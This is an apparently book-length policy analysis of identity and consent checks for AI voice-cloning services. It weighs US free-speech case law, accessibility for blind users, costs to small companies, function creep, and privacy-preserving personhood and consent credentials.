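Some people will stay silent if they have to give their name first. The leading American case on this is the Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required election literature to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible for it. A school official complained, and the state fined her $100.

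The Court ruled for her by seven votes to two, after her death. It described anonymous pamphleteering as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Because the law burdened political speech, Ohio had to show that it was narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest. The state offered two interests:

- **Informing voters.** The Court replied that the name of a private citizen whom readers have never heard of adds little to a leaflet.
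- **Preventing fraud and libel.** The Court took this more seriously, but Ohio already had laws against false election statements. The naming rule also covered truthful leaflets, lone individuals and leaflets distributed months before a vote.

Two differences from Ohio's law would help defend a know-your-user rule. The rule applies to imitation rather than to election speech in general, and users give their names to the service rather than to the audience. The Supreme Court thought that reporting campaign spending to an election commission was less intrusive than signing a leaflet. It also accepted that a state might be able to justify "a more limited identification requirement". The Court quoted another Ohio law, which prohibited issuing campaign statements under another person's name without authorisation, but declined to rule on it.

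McIntyre signed as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which sounds like an organisation, although she had acted alone apart from some help from her son and a friend. A rule that made services check anyone who claimed to speak for a group would have stopped her. The rule should apply only to claims to speak for organisations that exist, so that people can still use a made-up group name as a pseudonym.

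Having to give a name privately can also deter people. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas described a dispute from 1787, when Americans were debating whether to adopt the Constitution. Benjamin Russell, a Boston editor who supported it, refused to print its opponents unless they left their names with him, to be "handed to the publick, if required". The opponents accused him of destroying the liberty of the press. Russell's policy closely resembles that of a service that keeps users' names for the police, but he was a private editor, and the First Amendment restricts governments. A law that forced an AI company to ask for names could therefore violate it, while a company that chose to ask would not.

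### Age checks in Texas

Thirty years later, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court was more willing to accept an identity check. The case concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or data from transactions such as a mortgage. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

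The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The decision depended on how strictly judges should examine a law that burdens speech. "Strict scrutiny" requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. "Intermediate scrutiny" requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority chose the intermediate test because children have no right to see this material and proof of age is an ordinary way to keep them from it. It considered the burden on adults incidental.

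Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny. She argued that some adults would give up lawful material for fear that a website might sell their details or that hackers or a subpoena might expose them. The majority replied that the sites and their contractors have every incentive to protect users' privacy.

A government defending a know-your-user law could use the majority's reasoning. The Supreme Court treats fraud, like obscenity, as unprotected speech. The government could argue that the law only prevents fraud, by ordinary means, and that the burden on honest users is incidental.

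The comparison is weaker than it looks because Texas barred only minors from the material, and an age check could identify them. An identity document can't show whether someone will use a cloned voice for fraud or for a joke. The *Paxton* majority also agreed with the dissent that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban. Political parody is fully protected, so the decision probably supports a law about requests for money more than one about imitating ministers.

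Civil-liberties groups dislike the ruling itself. The free-speech organisation FIRE objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the Court relaxed the test for a law that targets lawful speech by its content. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* finds it hard to reconcile the Court's two main holdings: that adults have no right to see this material without first verifying their age, and that bans and burdens can face different tests. The Congressional Research Service (2025) was more neutral but thought the decision might open the way to more age-verification laws.

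### A satirist, a whistleblower and a woman in hiding

Courts have largely sided with satirists who use AI to imitate politicians. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, which the satirical news site the Babylon Bee had challenged. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, reports that the court thought digitally altered content raised a new kind of question but saw no reason to abandon established free-speech principles. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, describes how a judge permanently blocked a similar law in Hawaii. The plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), said Hawaii's legislators had rejected an exemption for parody.

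Both laws restricted what people could distribute, and a check before the service makes a clone is a smaller burden. But a law that required the governor's consent would let him veto the parody, and it would probably fail in court like the other two. If the service asked only for the parodist's name, the governor couldn't veto the parody, but he might later try to find out who made it.

Suppose a nurse wants to describe billing fraud at her hospital, using software that gives her a generic voice. A know-your-user rule should not require her to identify herself, because she isn't imitating anyone, whereas a know-your-customer (KYC) rule would have required her name when she opened the account. The know-your-user rule is safer for her as long as the service applies it accurately. If a filter wrongly flagged her as posing as a hospital spokeswoman, the service would demand her passport just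 when being identified could harm her most.

MLRC's *Digital Review* (2026), a media-law bulletin, notes efforts by the Department of Homeland Security to unmask anonymous critics in proceedings in northern California. The bulletin also reports that an appeals court lifted an injunction against a Kentucky law that requires registered sex offenders to use their legal names on social media. The court held that the plaintiff's challenge to the law as a whole hadn't met the rigorous test suggested by the Supreme Court. The ruling doesn't settle whether real-name laws are constitutional, but it shows that opponents may find it hard to block one before the state has applied it to anyone.

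A know-your-user rule could help or harm a woman hiding from a violent former partner. A consent check might stop him from cloning her voice to ask her sister where she lives. But if she used a realistic synthetic face to take part in an online support group, the service might ask who she was. He could then try to get her name and address from its database, for instance by falsely complaining that she was impersonating somebody. At the least, a service should never give a user's identity to a complainant without a court order, though she would be safer still if it had never collected her name.

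### People the checks shut out

Many identity checks are designed for people who have documents, can see a screen and can hold a camera steady. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services. They interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind, and analysed 219 Reddit posts.

Identity checks meant to improve security can force people to expose their personal information. Participants struggled with selfies, photographs of documents and liveness checks that they couldn't complete alone. Many turned to relatives or other helpers, who then saw their personal details. Going to an office didn't always solve the problem, because some offices had inaccessible kiosks or made people say their Social Security numbers aloud in public.

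The largest group of Reddit posts, 91, concerned impersonation and fraud, while 52 concerned failed logins and 34 inaccessible verification. Blind people need protection from impersonators as well as relief from the checks. The study is small and deals with American public benefits, where people who fail a check can lose their income. Failing a check at a voice-cloning service usually matters less, except to people who depend on a synthetic voice.

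Alternative ways to verify identity can have their own barriers. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration ended verification by telephone for many services, so people had to use its website or visit an office. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that about eight million older Americans have a condition or disability that makes travel difficult. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare, among others.

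For voice cloning, a spoken consent check should suit most blind people better than a selfie, if the software can read the sentence aloud to them first. A person who can't speak needs a selfie or another check that doesn't require speech. The rule could require at least two routes that depend on different abilities, plus staff to help people who can use none of them. Fraudsters would try whichever route was weakest, so the staff would need time and training, which cost more than software.

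Requiring identity documents can also shut out people who have none. According to figures in *Personhood credentials*, about 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Having an official identity doesn't guarantee access either. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* mentions reports that failures of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, kept eligible people from getting food rations. A consent recording requires no identity documents, which is another reason to reserve document checks for the riskiest requests.

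### What a small company pays

A company has to build the checks, write the contracts and hire somebody to handle appeals, however many customers it has. Suppose this costs $300,000 a year. A service with three million customers would pay 10 cents per customer. One with 3,000 customers would pay $100 per customer, more than the $60 a year it would earn from a $5-a-month subscription.

The trial court in the Texas case found that age verification would cost websites at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks, or 40 cents each. In her dissent, Kagan noted Texas's boast that the expense had driven one major operator out of the state.

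A small company could buy identity checks from a specialist instead of building its own system. Van Valkenburgh and Miers want a bank or other trusted body to check a person once and many companies to accept the result. They call this "passportable ID". It would save a new voice-cloning service most of the cost of checking documents, but the service would still have to check consent for each voice.

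However, shared verification could create new dominant firms. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few issuers control access to economic or civic life. Exempting small companies would avoid that but send impersonators to the exempt services. A better compromise might be to require the cheap consent recording from every service and let small ones refuse the risky requests that call for an identity document. Small services would lose some business but wouldn't need staff to check documents.

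### From one use to the next

Even if the first rule is modest, governments and companies may find new uses for the system built to identify users. DiResta gives the history of the American Social Security number, which the government introduced in 1936 to track pension payments. The card carried a notice that it was not for identification. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in new systems that needed to identify people. The tax authorities adopted it in 1962, banks had to collect it from 1970, and private companies started using it because almost everyone had one.

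Identity checks for AI services could expand in the same way. Reason argues that the chatbot bill defines its target so loosely that people might have to show identification to use a language tutor or talk to a video-game character. A company that already checks passports for voice cloning would spend little to extend the checks to these services, so it would have less reason to oppose the requirement.

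Supporters can reply that the law could forbid other uses of the data and expire unless renewed. Both limits would help, but a later legislature could repeal them, much as Roosevelt's order changed how the Social Security number was used while the card stayed the same.

The design of the check offers more durable protection. A consent recording for one voice would be of little use to an agency that wanted the speaker's age, nationality or criminal record, whereas a scanned passport shows at least age and nationality and would be useful to almost any agency. Estonia tries to discourage misuse by keeping a log that shows citizens who has looked at their data and when.

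### Should people have to identify themselves online?

In a Harvard working paper, *Identity Assurance in an Era of Digital Disruption*, Fiske (2023) argues for a planned move to widespread online identity assurance over about ten years. Fiske believes generative AI has changed the balance of risks and benefits on the anonymous internet, and expects machines to soon reproduce human speech, text, appearance and activity perfectly. If society does nothing, Fiske warns, the resulting fraud, blackmail, disinformation and election manipulation will damage trust and the online economy. Fiske argues that a controlled transition would at least let people plan for the change.

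Writing for Coin Center, Van Valkenburgh and Miers argue that existing know-your-customer (KYC) checks cost financial companies a lot of money, expose their customers and stop very little crime. They anticipate the objection that seizures of criminal money don't measure deterrence, and answer that the checks may deter the wrong people, because ordinary customers give up on opening an account while criminals find a way around the checks. They also fear political abuse, and cite Canada's freezing of protesters' bank accounts in 2022 without judicial process.

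Their evidence that KYC fails comes largely from Pol's studies, which can't establish how much crime the checks prevent. Coin Center also represents cryptocurrency interests, which would benefit from lighter identity rules. But its report would still allow banks to ask for proof, and would require them to accept certified digital credentials showing that a customer meets a condition. It also recommends that banks collect less personal information over time.

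DiResta takes a position between these two. She would demand strong proof in banking and health care but leave much of the internet open to anonymous and unverified users. The public seems to agree. In a survey she ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75 per cent of respondents said they would use digital credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25 per cent would use them for social media.

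A know-your-user rule fits DiResta's approach better than Fiske's because it leaves most uses alone. It would still require people such as the satirist to give their names, unless they could prove the facts the service needed without doing so.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Suppose Nadia runs an anonymous podcast about corruption in her town. Her co-host, Omar, has agreed to let her clone his voice to correct mistakes. The cloning service needs to know that a real person is asking and that Omar consents, but it doesn't need either name.

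A personhood credential could provide the first proof, in four steps:

1. **Nadia enrols.** She shows her passport to an issuer, perhaps the agency that grants driver's licences. The issuer checks that she hasn't already had a credential from it.
2. **The issuer signs.** Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a digital signature to it without seeing the number. Nobody else can produce that signature.
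3. **The phone makes a pseudonym.** It combines the secret number with the cloning service's name and scrambles the result in a way that is practically impossible to reverse.
4. **The phone proves that the pseudonym is genuine.** It shows that it holds a number with a valid signature, and that the pseudonym came from that number, without revealing either the number or the signature.

This is one possible design. In symbols, the third step is:

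pseudonym = H(secret number, name of service)

H is a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its inputs. The same inputs always give the same result, so Nadia has the same pseudonym whenever she returns to the service. If the service bans her, she can't use that credential to open a new account. Other services see different pseudonyms and can't link them, even if they compare records with the issuer.

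The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof. In a simple version, the service sends the phone unpredictable challenges, and only a phone that holds the secret can keep answering them correctly. The phone mixes a new random number into each answer, so the service learns nothing about the secret.

None of this establishes that Omar agreed. *Personhood credentials* acknowledges that a service can't use such a credential to confirm that people are copying their own likeness and not somebody else's. Nadia therefore needs a second credential:

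1. **Omar consents.** He reads a new sentence to a verification company, which compares his voice with the recording that Nadia wants to upload.
2. **The company signs a permission.** It contains Omar's name, a fingerprint of the recording, the permitted use, an end date and Nadia's pseudonym.
3. **Nadia's phone shows part of it.** The service sees everything except Omar's name. This is called selective disclosure.
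4. **The service checks the match.** It confirms the company's signature, then compares the fingerprint with the upload and the pseudonym with Nadia's.

The table compares these two proofs with an ordinary identity check.

| | Passport and selfie | Personhood credential | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that a real person is asking | Yes, unless forged | Yes, unless borrowed | No |
| Shows that the person imitated agreed | No | No | Yes, if the company checked properly |
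| Gives the service a legal name | Yes | No | No |
| Lets the service ban the user | Yes | Yes, by pseudonym | No, though it can refuse the permission |
| Lets police trace the user through the service | Usually | No | Only if the verification company knows who Nadia is |

### What credentials can't do

The proofs are only as reliable as the organisations that issue them. DiResta reports that the founder of one provider, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". A zero-knowledge proof based on one of the other eight million would prove nothing about the ID's holder, even if the cryptography were sound.

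The credentials also shift some problems from services to issuers. Issuers may have to check passports, so they could leak personal data and turn away people without identity documents. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. *Personhood credentials* recommends several issuers, so that no single one decides who counts as a person. But a banned user could return with a second credential from another issuer. The paper accepts this because a limit of a few credentials per person still prevents anyone from running thousands of accounts.

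People can also lend or sell their credentials. The paper predicts "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand their accounts to bots, if services don't limit how many accounts one credential can open. Services could require holders to verify again periodically. Ide and Sharma, who interviewed 23 people for a later study also called *Personhood credentials*, found support for regular biometric checks and expiring credentials. But frequent biometric checks would bring back much of the inconvenience and some of the privacy risk.

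A credential that had to be renewed with a selfie would also exclude some of the people whom a passport check excludes. Ide and Sharma's participants often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints. But fingerprints were the most accessible and trusted method in an earlier survey of 325 blind and low-vision people, which Oommen and Sharma cite.

The hardest conflict is with law enforcement. If Nadia turned out to be a fraudster, the service could ban her pseudonym, but it couldn't tell the police who she was. The issuer would know that she held a credential but not where she had used it. One solution is to attach her encrypted name and let a court order a separate body to unlock it. That would make her traceable again, but it would also give a government or a thief a way to unmask her. Van Valkenburgh and Miers list "no backdoor" first among their principles for digital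 identity.

How much this matters depends on the kind of impersonation. The athletic director couldn't have produced the principal's consent, so a service that required it could have refused him without knowing his name. A consent requirement wouldn't stop a romance fraudster who invents a face, because he needs nobody's consent. A personhood credential would show that he was a real person and let the service ban him, but his victims would have no name to give the police. Legislators would have to choose between anonymity and traceability for uses like his, and they could require a name for those uses without requiring one from Nadia.
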